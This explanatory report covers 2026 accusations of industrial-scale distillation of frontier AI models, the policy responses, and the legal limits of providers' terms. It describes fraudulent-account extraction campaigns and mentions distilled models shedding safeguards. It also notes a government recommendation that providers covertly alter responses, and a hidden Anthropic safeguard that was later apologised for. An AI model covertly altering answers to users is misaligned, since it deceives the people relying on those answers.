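Distillation became more useful once teacher models produced long chains of reasoning. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 8 to 15 out of 30, and the score reached 17 when the researchers made the model reason for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

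DeepSeek ran a more informative comparison in January 2025, because it had full access to the teacher, its own R1 model. Training a small model on a strong teacher's output worked much better than letting it improve by trial and error. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, scored 47.0% on the same competition. A second copy, trained on about 800,000 examples that included R1's output, scored 72.6%.

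Both experiments started from capable models, and a thousand examples probably brought out skills Qwen already had more than they taught it new mathematics. The student models were also fairly small, so the results don't show how much a company training a frontier model would gain.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a test in which it trained student models on coding and defensive-security tasks. Students that received the teacher model's exact reasoning did better than those that received summaries of it (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). This helps explain why providers guard a model's reasoning more closely than its final answers.

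### The allegations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges to them, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said the companies had broken its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it doesn't sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

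| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, scores for other answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by AI agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents and their use of tools |

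The number of exchanges is a poor guide to what each company gained. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the total, but its 150,000 exchanges are 150 times the number of examples Muennighoff's team needed to nearly double a model's score. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. In doing so, a large company did the same thing as the fifth project in the earlier comparison.

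Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use of a coding tool.

At the prices and lengths assumed above, 13 million exchanges would cost about $1.4 million. The real bill could have been quite different, because MiniMax used earlier Claude models and coding agents tend to read long inputs.

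Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions, which it based on technical records and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. It didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check the counts. It also didn't measure how much the exchanges had improved the three companies' models.

Other American providers made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told lawmakers it had seen activity "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", according to MEXC's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese AI Firms*. Google's threat-intelligence group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning and called such extraction a form of intellectual property theft. It attributed the attempts it had seen to companies and researchers around the world, not only in China.

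### Whether copied models lose their safeguards

Anthropic argued in the February post that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop bioweapons or attack computer systems. It added that the danger grows if developers release these models openly, because no government can then control where they spread.

A student model could plausibly pick up its teacher's skill without its caution. It learns what its training data contain, and a company that collects millions of coding answers will collect few refusals. The student also can't inherit the classifiers that check requests to Claude, since those are separate systems.

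But developers can add safeguards or leave them out whether they distill a model or train one from scratch. Distillation makes powerful models available sooner to companies that might be careless.

By October, Anthropic had named Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, as an example of a company that had distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Zhipu's newest open-weight model could, as a result, build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had considered it too dangerous for general release.

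This is the best evidence for the safety argument, but it is also evidence of the risks of open weights. The committees add that anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Careful safety training by Zhipu would therefore have given limited protection once the weights were public, regardless of where the model's abilities came from.

### The replies from China

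Moonshot and MiniMax had not formally responded by late February, according to Tiger Brokers' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build its new Kimi K3 model. Moonshot had not responded to that accusation either, according to Park's (2026) *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*.

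China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the July accusation. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry called the charges baseless and a double standard, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, without naming any. CSET points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries.

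The ministry also pointed to how soon Chinese models follow American ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, five weeks after Fable 5, and Constantin (2026) recalls in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that the US government had Fable 5 switched off in June. That left little time to collect answers and almost none to use them in pretraining, which takes far longer than fine-tuning. The timing therefore makes it unlikely that K3's abilities came mainly from Fable 5, but Moonshot could still have used Fable 5's answers in a late round of fine-tuning.

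### The US government's response

The White House took up the companies' complaint in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that included protecting frontier models from distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

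The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the day before Kratsios sent his memo. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the vote as 43 to 0. The bill would have the government assess distillation attacks, publish a list of the foreign organisations responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

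The bill would make providers' terms more important. In *How to fix the AI model theft bill* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but objects that it defines model extraction too broadly, relying heavily on violations of terms of service. Those terms differ between providers, and companies can rewrite them. A foreign hospital that trained a classifier on a model's labels might fall within the definition with one provider but not with another, although the government would have little reason to sanction a hospital.

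A smaller bipartisan bill from October would have federal officials write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" (quoted in Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). American companies need a licence to supply certain goods and technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. The Commerce Department also began investigating whether Chinese companies were getting access to advanced American chips (Schwartz, *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*). But by October the government had not put any developer on the list over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking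 Action*, 2026).

The government made its most detailed accusations in September, in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They said it greatly shortened development and reduced its cost, but gave no figures for either.

Some details are careless. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI released it under a licence that allows anyone to train on its outputs. These mistakes don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat every entry as evidence of wrongdoing.

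The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Buying that data would add little to the total, since a billion output tokens would cost $50,000 at Fable 5's price. The larger omission is what American companies spent developing the teacher models.

The agencies recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. Anthropic had apologised three months earlier for a hidden safeguard that worked similarly but targeted a different kind of request.

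### Slowing other developers is a separate aim

In the June system card, Anthropic lists "distillation attempts" and "accelerating frontier AI development" as separate targets for its classifiers. A model trained to imitate another usually remains less capable than the original, so distillation mainly helps developers catch up, while engineering help can also advance the frontier. The two concerns overlap when a developer has weaker safeguards than Anthropic.

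In February, Anthropic also argued that distillation undermines US export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. It said distillation lets Chinese companies close the gap that the controls are meant to preserve, and that people then mistake the copied abilities for proof that the controls don't work. Anthropic added that distilling on this scale itself requires advanced chips, which it considers a further reason to restrict them.

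The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in *Anthropic alleges large-scale distillation campaigns targeting Claude* (2026) that the controls don't generally forbid American companies from selling model access in China. Anthropic's regional restrictions on Chinese customers are therefore company policy, even if the company adopted them for national security reasons.

### Whether the clauses protect Anthropic's market position

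Critics suspect that providers use safety as a pretext for keeping out competitors. mkotlikov makes this argument about ordinary software companies. Anthropic bans products that compete with its own, and it keeps adding products, so a company can come under the ban without changing anything it does. For example, Harvey and Legora, which sell software for legal work, build on Claude and now compete with the legal features of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general work agent.

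The safety argument does not account for this example, because a contract-review tool that runs on Claude keeps Claude's safeguards. Anthropic's commercial terms also depend on whether a model competes with Anthropic. If safety were their main purpose, they would depend instead on what the model can do and how well its developer protects it.

Anthropic already had a competing-use clause in September 2023, more than two years before it published the February allegations. It may have had safety in mind even then, but such clauses are also common commercial terms, so the company didn't need a safety reason to include one.

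Anthropic can fairly reply that a rule may serve both commercial and safety purposes. A laboratory that copies Claude takes Anthropic's customers and may also release a dangerous model, and the revenue Anthropic protects pays for its safety research. This argument is strongest for the campaigns Anthropic described in February, in which large companies apparently used false accounts to copy advanced abilities. It is much weaker for the usage policy's restriction on support-ticket classifiers, which neither threaten Anthropic's market nor spread dangerous skills.

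Commercial interest therefore explains more of the wording than safety does. Anthropic may still care mostly about safety when it decides which customers to pursue, but it has published too little about those decisions for outsiders to tell.

### Whether AI companies can object to copying

Many people mocked the February allegations because AI companies had built their own models from other people's work. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who wrote, "How the turn tables." Five months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. That was about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

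Anthropic's best reply is that it objects to how the companies got access, not to distillation itself. In February it called distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" that laboratories apply to their own models. In the system card, Anthropic says its web crawler follows site owners' robots.txt instructions and doesn't enter pages that require a password or sign-in. By contrast, it says, the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to reach a service that was closed to them.

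That distinction is real, but it doesn't justify using the pirated books, and it leaves the question of fairness open. Anthropic asks other developers to get permission in advance but expects website owners to opt out. Most people who wrote the web pages in Claude's training data never agreed to that use, and a robots.txt file protects only those who know about it and control the site.

The objection shows inconsistency, but distillation could still be harmful. If a copied model can help people attack hospitals, it is just as dangerous however Anthropic collected its own data.

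### The cost to honest researchers

On their own, the clauses most affect the people who pose the least risk, such as a doctoral student who might give up a project after reading the terms. They won't deter a company willing to create thousands of false accounts.

Technical defences inconvenience honest users too. Anthropic estimated in October that its new measures had cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Its classifiers flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests by mistake, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), but a blocked request can still cost money, as it can under the frontier-development safeguard. If the rate applies to each request, a researcher who sends 50,000 could lose up to 50, which is a nuisance but much less disruptive than a ban on the whole project.

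After the February campaigns, Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, security-research programmes and start-ups, because people had used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. The reason is sensible, but the extra checks fall on the groups that delays harm most.

Uncertainty may hinder researchers more than either measure. In *Anthropic alleges large-scale distillation campaigns targeting Claude*, one adviser recommends that developers assume they may not train on outputs unless the terms explicitly permit it, and that they record the source and licence of every training example. A company with a legal department can follow this advice, but a small open-source project that builds on public datasets often can't.

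Providers could reduce these drawbacks without giving up much protection. They could license small academic projects to study distillation, capping the number of answers and banning the release of general-purpose models, while still forbidding industrial copying. Some risk would remain, since Muennighoff's team needed only 1,000 examples, but providers could vet applicants.

Researchers can also use an open-weight teacher model whose licence allows training on its outputs. That works well for studying the method, but not for finding out what a student model can learn from Claude.

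### Anthropic and open weights

Anthropic is more guarded about open-weight models than its rivals. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX added their names over the weekend, and that by Monday Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory that hadn't signed. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the entire technology industry "save for Anthropic" had come out in favour of open-source AI.

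Anthropic's decision not to sign the letter does not necessarily mean it wants a ban, and its terms apply equally to open and closed rivals. In its February post, Anthropic worries that once a model's weights are openly released, nobody can recall them or control who uses them. That concern applies just as much to models trained without Claude's outputs.

Supporting open weights also doesn't commit a company to letting others train on its outputs. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all signed the letter but still restrict customers from using their hosted services to train competing models.

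## How the rules are enforced and whether they would hold in court

AI providers mostly enforce these rules by closing accounts. As of 6 December 2026, none appears to have sued anyone for training a model on its outputs, so no court appears to have decided whether the rules are valid. Under American law, a provider would have a fairly strong case against people who use false accounts to reach its model, and a much weaker one against a paying customer who trains on its outputs. It may have no case against someone who downloads a dataset of its outputs that somebody else published.

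### What providers do without a court

A hosted provider can stop serving a customer as soon as it believes the customer has broken the rules, without first convincing a judge. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Mark Lemley, who teaches law at Stanford, note in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that monitoring accounts for misuse can mean examining confidential material.

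A single request rarely shows whether someone plans to train on the answer. Providers therefore look for patterns, such as large volumes of similar requests or many accounts that act together.

Providers also have milder options than closing an account. They limit how many requests each account can send in a given time, which slows down a distiller with one account but not one with thousands. Google's 2025 documentation for the Gemini API described a series of steps: emailing the developer, limiting access, suspending it and, as a last resort, closing the account. OpenAI's consumer terms let the company suspend or terminate an account for a breach and let the user appeal, but they don't set out a similar sequence. Gemini app users have more to lose, because Google reserves the right to delete their whole Google account, including their email.

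Regional limits restrict access before anyone breaks a rule. Anthropic refuses to sell Claude commercially in China, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from there in July 2024, and Google leaves mainland China off its list of regions for the Gemini API. These limits also help a provider's legal position, because customers who disguise their location break an access rule however they use the outputs.

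Anthropic can also enforce a competing-use clause through its frontier-development safeguard, which withholds help instead of punishing the customer afterwards. But no provider can recover answers that a customer has already saved.

### When Anthropic cut off OpenAI

In the best-known case, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to the Claude API on 29 July 2025, and Wired reported it three days later, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code to test GPT-5, which the company was about to release, according to Crouse's *Claude API Controversy* (2025).

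Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said it was no surprise that OpenAI's technical staff were using Anthropic's coding tools before the GPT-5 launch, but he called their use "a direct violation of our terms of service". Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, which quotes the Wired report, cites the clause against building a competing product.

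OpenAI called what it had done "industry standard". It said it respected the decision but found it disappointing, because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. The American Bazaar reported that Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

The two accounts are compatible. Neither company suggested in its statement that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on Claude's answers, so the dispute was about whether testing counts as building. If OpenAI's engineers compared the two models and then improved GPT-5 where Claude did better, they were arguably using Claude to build a competitor. It would be much harder to apply the clause to a comparison that only produced a chart for the launch. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no exemption for benchmarking, so the access it offered depended on its goodwill.

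OpenAI's point about its own API was a complaint about fairness, not a legal defence, because OpenAI's generosity doesn't change what it agreed to in another company's contract.

Anthropic had already cut off Windsurf, a start-up that makes a coding tool, while OpenAI was reportedly trying to buy it. OpenAI later made a similar decision about Cursor after SpaceX bought it. A business that builds on one of these models can therefore lose access because of who owns it, even if it follows every rule.

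### What a provider would have to prove

A provider that wanted damages or a court order would have to sue. The table lists the main claims available in the United States, where most of these companies are based.

| Claim | What the provider must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The customer agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss | Copyright law may override the clause, and strangers never agreed to it |
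| Copyright infringement | The provider owns a copyright in what the defendant copied | Outputs probably have no human author |
| Trade secret misappropriation | Someone obtained a protected secret by improper means | A distiller sees the answers, not the weights |
| Unlawful computer access | Someone accessed the service without authorisation and caused at least $5,000 of loss | Misusing access that the provider granted doesn't count |

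The most obvious legal claim is breach of contract, and a provider can usually show that a contract exists. American courts generally enforce online terms if a person clicked to accept them. They are less consistent when a site only displays a link to the terms near a sign-in button, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, puts such terms "somewhere in the middle". Anthropic requires people to accept its terms when they create an account, so Claude users would struggle to argue that they never agreed to them.

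Google's claim that people accept its terms just by using its services is weaker. In 2024 a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram posts without logging in. A researcher who has used Google Search but never signed in could make a similar argument about Gemini answers found online.

The provider would then have to prove a breach, which would be the first serious test of words such as "compete" and "develop". It would also have to prove a loss. A distiller who used the API has already paid for the answers, so the loss would have to come from customers who left for the student model. It is hard to show how many left because of the distillation, especially if the rival also had good engineers and its own data.

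### People who never agreed to the terms

A contract binds only those who agree to it. Suppose a doctoral student breaks OpenAI's terms by publishing 50,000 ChatGPT answers for others to train on, and a start-up with no OpenAI account downloads them. OpenAI may have a claim against the student but probably has none against the start-up, which never agreed to the terms. A copyright owner, however, can enforce the copyright against anyone, with or without a contract.

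Henderson and Lemley point out that outputs spread without any record. Paid data labellers paste in chatbot answers without saying so, and researchers upload collections of outputs under licences they had no right to choose. American courts have sometimes let restrictions follow a physical object or a copy of a program to its next owner, but a chatbot's answer is plain text with no licence attached.

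A provider can still pursue the customer who passed on the answers. Henderson and Lemley think this would often fail because AI companies generally don't restrict sharing. That is less true of current terms. SpaceXSI forbids business customers from letting third parties train on outputs, and Anthropic forbids them from supporting someone else's attempt to build a competitor. But the person who published the dataset may be a student with little money, and the provider still couldn't pursue the company that benefited.

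Commercial resellers create the same problem on a larger scale. Variant's *License to Distill* describes a market in recorded model outputs, in which the buyer who uses them for distillation never deals with the provider. Variant is a venture capital firm that invests in technology meant to reduce dependence on the large laboratories, so it has an interest in distillation being legal, but its account of this rule is standard contract law. To hold the buyer liable, the provider would have to show that the buyer and the reseller had acted together.

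### Why copyright offers little help

To sue for copyright infringement, a provider must own a copyright in something the defendant copied. Someone who distills a model copies its outputs, and American copyright protects only works with a human author. In guidance from March 2023, the US Copyright Office gave the example of someone who asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The person chooses the subject, but the model determines the rhymes and wording, so the poem gets no protection. A person who heavily rewrites the poem may own a copyright in the changes, but the provider does not.

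Even if outputs did qualify for copyright, OpenAI and Anthropic assign their rights in them to the user. Anthropic makes this assignment conditional on compliance with its terms, so it could argue that it kept its rights in answers that a rule-breaker collected. But this would not help if the answers had no copyright.

A provider could instead claim a copyright in the model's weights. The distiller never sees the weights, so the provider would have to argue that the outputs are adaptations of them, as a film can be of a novel. That argument is weak, partly because an automatic training process sets the weights and partly because copyright doesn't cover methods of operation.

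A claim based on the training data would be even more awkward. Other people own most of that data, and the provider would be arguing that its outputs are adaptations of it. Authors who sue AI companies could use that argument against them.

The distiller would also claim fair use, which allows some copying without permission, particularly when the copy serves a new purpose. Anthropic used the same defence when authors sued it, and Judge William Alsup accepted it for the training itself. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims. A provider's best precedent is probably Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence, in which a court rejected fair use for a start-up that had copied summaries from the Westlaw legal database to train a competing search tool. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia has since ruled against the start-up too, but said it was not deciding a case about generative AI, according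 to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. People wrote Westlaw's summaries, so the precedent doesn't solve the problem of outputs with no human author.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

The lack of a copyright can also weaken a provider's contract claim. Under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law displaces state law, including contract law, that intrudes on the area it governs. A court may therefore refuse to enforce a contract that gives a company something close to a copyright in material that Congress left free for everyone. This can apply even if the material doesn't qualify for copyright, as long as it is the kind of thing that copyright deals with, such as text, images or code.

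American courts disagree about how far this goes. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract affects only its parties while a copyright affects everyone. Many courts follow that decision, and a provider would much prefer to sue in one of them.

The appeals court in New York took a different view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the songs, and Google said it had paid the owners. The court held that copyright law displaced the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, as copyright does.

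Henderson and Lemley consider this almost the same situation as distillation. An AI company also wants to control text it doesn't own. The defendants' uses of the text are less alike, because Google showed the lyrics to its own users, while a distiller uses the answers to train a model and may never show them to anyone. A provider would argue that its clause restricts a particular use, not just copying. It could add that its customers promised to pay for the service, since courts are less likely to override a contract that includes such a promise.

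In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), Judge Alsup asked more broadly whether the contract undermined the purposes of copyright law. X had sued over the collection and sale of public posts that its users had written. Alsup found that X was trying to create a private copyright system through standard terms that hundreds of millions of people had to accept. Enforcing those terms would have let X exclude others from material it didn't own, deprived them of fair use and removed facts such as user names from the public domain.

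Guy Rub, a law professor whose work Henderson and Lemley draw on, welcomed the decision in a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*. He argued that courts had wasted effort asking whether contracts resemble copyright, when the important question is whether they undercut copyright policy. That approach seems better suited to AI outputs, because it makes a court consider how the restriction affects other people. But the decision comes from one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it.

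Alsup also said he was not dealing with a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. A restriction a large customer negotiated and signed should therefore be more likely to hold up in court than one a student accepted by clicking a button.

The strength of a preemption argument also depends on the wording of the clause. Preemption is a natural argument against Anthropic's output-training clause, which restricts what people do with text. It is weaker against the competing-use clause when a rival asks Claude to debug a training cluster, because Anthropic would then be objecting to the engineering help rather than the copying of an answer. It is even weaker against rules prohibiting false names, shared passwords and evading limits, since these have little to do with copying.

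Arguing against preemption would be embarrassing for Anthropic because it has already argued the opposite in court. When Reddit sued the company for collecting posts from its site in breach of its user agreement, Anthropic tried to move the case to federal court by arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. In March 2026 a federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court, according to Variant. The ruling decided only which court should hear the case. Still, it gives Anthropic a helpful precedent against distillers, but it also weakens the company's defence against Reddit.

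European courts may be more willing to enforce such a contract. In Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU's database directive does not stop a company from using a contract to restrict the use of a database that neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects. A provider could argue by analogy that it may also use a contract to restrict the use of unprotected answers.

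### False accounts, trade secrets and computer access

Under trade secret law, how a distiller got the answers could matter more than the training itself. The law protects information that its owner took reasonable steps to keep secret, and forbids others to get it by improper means. It expressly allows reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully acquired product to learn how it works. A paying customer who studies Claude's answers can rely on that permission. Someone who opened an account under a false name is in a worse position, because the law counts misrepresentation as improper means.

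The provider would still have to identify the secret. Its weights and training methods qualify, but a distiller sees only the model's answers, which the provider sends to any paying customer. Variant mentions an appeals court ruling that using bots to collect far more data than a person could gather by hand may be improper, even if each item was public. According to Variant, no court has accepted that a large collection of outputs can substitute for the secrets behind them. The detailed reasoning that some models produce would be a better candidate when providers hide it from customers.

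The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, deals only with access. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who have permission to use a computer system don't violate the Act merely by using the system for a forbidden purpose. So a customer who trains a model on answers from a valid account probably hasn't violated the Act, even if the provider's terms prohibit the training.

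Courts have accepted, however, that someone who returns through fake accounts after a provider revokes their access is acting without authorisation. Closing an account can therefore strengthen a later lawsuit if the provider can show that the same people came back. The provider must also show at least $5,000 of loss, and courts disagree about whether the cost of investigating the intrusion counts.

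Older property law gives providers little extra help. A claim for interference with a company's servers normally requires harm to the servers, but a customer who pays for each request is using capacity the provider wants to sell. An unjust enrichment claim against a distiller also depends on how it got access. A court dismissed an unjust enrichment claim against Meta that rested on copying books, but the judge in Reddit's case allowed one to proceed because Reddit had also alleged bypassed safeguards and misrepresentation.

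The campaigns Anthropic described in February 2026, which used thousands of fraudulent accounts, fit these laws better than anything an academic researcher is likely to do. But Anthropic would have what Variant calls "a right without a remedy", because the accused companies are in China, where an American judgment would be hard to enforce.

### The competition-law argument

A customer could also argue that the clauses are unlawful. American companies are generally free to refuse to deal with a rival, as Anthropic did with OpenAI. Courts are more suspicious when a company sells to everyone on condition that they don't use the product to compete. Henderson and Lemley think competing-use clauses are the least likely of all AI terms to survive, because they openly restrict competition and come closest to creating a copyright by contract, which makes preemption more likely. In 2024 a court refused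 to dismiss a complaint that LinkedIn had given better data access to companies that agreed not to compete with it.

The customer would usually have to show that the clause harms competition in the market as a whole. That is difficult while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others compete fiercely and open-weight models offer another source of outputs. The clauses are also narrower than a full non-compete agreement, because a company may build a rival to Claude as long as it doesn't use Claude to do so. The customer's argument would be stronger if every good model came with the same restriction, because a newcomer would then have no alternative. Anthropic's description of its ban as standard across the industry therefore slightly weakens its own case.

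Henderson and Lemley also mention that California voids non-compete agreements, but they overstate how much this helps a business customer. The California Supreme Court held in Ixchel v. Biogen (2020) that restraints between businesses are void only if they do more harm than good to competition, so the automatic ban mainly protects employees.

In the EU, a customer could rely on Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. EU rules exempt many agreements between suppliers and customers, but not non-compete obligations that last more than five years or have no end date, and the AI clauses have no fixed end date. Providers could reply that the clauses only restrict how customers use a service and don't stop them from making competing products. Even without the exemption, a clause would not automatically be illegal,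 and its effects would need to be assessed. A customer could also rely on Article 102, which bans abuse of a dominant position, but would have to prove that the provider dominates its market. That might be easier to argue against Google than Anthropic, although Google's dominance in search doesn't establish dominance in AI models.

### Rules that deter people without a lawsuit

A clause that would fail in court can still change what people do. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, accusing them of breaching the terms through distillation. Many people also feel obliged to keep a promise that no court would enforce, and few students can afford to test one in court. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly than leave companies to write the rules.

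SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) opens by quoting Henderson and Lemley on the companies' hypocrisy. Critics later made the same charge about Anthropic's February 2026 allegations, but hypocrisy doesn't make a contract void.

McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that lasting advantage in AI comes less from individual outputs than from what systems learn through training, fine-tuning and feedback. He describes contracts as a "workaround" for controlling that learning. This explains why providers care so much about outputs that have no copyright.

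Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, consider voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. They see limited potential in better consent procedures. A penalty would deter companies more directly than a court's refusal to enforce a clause, because a company currently risks little by including a doubtful ban. But it would have to allow for companies that are honestly unsure whether a ban is enforceable, because American courts disagree so much about preemption.

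### Lawsuits and admissions

Providers have good reasons to avoid testing these rules in court. A loss might set a precedent against every similar clause. If a provider won, website owners could use the ruling to enforce their own bans on AI training, and AI companies depend on data from those websites. Henderson and Lemley suggest this dilemma may explain why Google has not sued the companies that collect YouTube videos in breach of its terms.

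Fastcase v. Alexi is one of the lawsuits closer to this issue so far, although it concerns licensed legal data rather than a model's outputs. Fastcase accused Alexi of breaching a data licence by using the data for a generative AI product. Alexi replied that the licence was never meant to prohibit this. Fastcase ended the licence and sued for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets, and in December 2025 Alexi asked the court to restore the arrangement while the case continued, according to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*. A ruling might show how judges interpret limits on AI training, but Fastcase and Alexi had a direct relationship and a specific licence, and a provider would have neither with someone who downloaded a public dataset.

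Researchers have often said openly that they trained on another company's outputs. Stanford's Alpaca team did, and projects such as GPT4All and OpenOrca published models or datasets built from OpenAI models' answers. None appears to have been sued over it.

Companies have been more guarded. In 2023 a news report alleged that a prominent Google researcher had resigned because the company was training on ChatGPT's answers, and Google denied training its Bard chatbot on them. DeepSeek came closer to an admission in the version of its R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, where it said that web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models but that it had not included them deliberately. OpenAI and the US government have accused it of doing much more. If DeepSeek's account were complete, OpenAI would have little basis for a contract claim over those pages,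 because DeepSeek would have collected the answers from other people's websites rather than from ChatGPT.
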